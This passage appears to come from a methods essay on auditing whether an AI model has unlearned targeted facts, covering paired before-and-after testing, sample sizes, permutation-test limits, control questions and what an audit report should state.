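Asking the same questions before and after usually reduces this number a lot. Some questions are harder than others, and a model that gets a question wrong the first time will probably get it wrong again. Comparing each question with itself cancels that variation, so only the answers that change matter. Suppose 10% of the answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The fall is still 8 points, but now

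n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08²) / 0.08² ≈ 140

The advantage shrinks if many answers flip in both directions. It also doesn't make the original audit conclusive. If two of the 25 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, two changes would still go in the same direction half the time by chance alone.

Rewording a question adds little independent evidence, because a model tends to get all the versions right or wrong together. Yang and Yeung average the results for each fact's wordings before comparing facts. One of their tests was too small to detect anything. With four forgotten facts and four never-learned ones, there are 70 ways to divide the eight results into two groups of four, so even the most extreme outcome would occur by luck 1 time in 70. Because they were judging up to 20 candidates at once, they needed a probability of 1 in 400 or lower. The test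 therefore could not reject any of the 820 candidates, however much they retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the lowest possible probability fell to 1 in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 candidates.

An auditor also needs a control group of unrelated questions. If accuracy falls by 8 points on questions near the target and by 7 points on unrelated ones, most of the loss near the target is general damage to the model, and specifying the target more precisely wouldn't have prevented it.

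### What an audit report should state

Someone who wants to check or repeat an audit would need the following from the report:

- the request in its original words, the target the engineer derived from it, and the standard of success
- the related facts that ought to change, in which direction, and who decided this before testing began
- where the questions came from, what share of the facts in the forget and retain texts they cover, and how the auditor handled facts found in both
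- the wordings, answer formats and languages in the test, with separate results for each
- what counted as a correct answer, and who or what judged it
- how many separate facts the auditor tested, and how many answers the model lost and gained on the same questions, with an interval for the difference
- the same figures for unrelated questions
- what access the testers had to the model, and how much information their prompts or further training could have added
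- the reference model or its substitute, how much repeated retraining runs differ, and which claims remain uncertified
- for a claim that data is gone, evidence that the stated procedure actually ran
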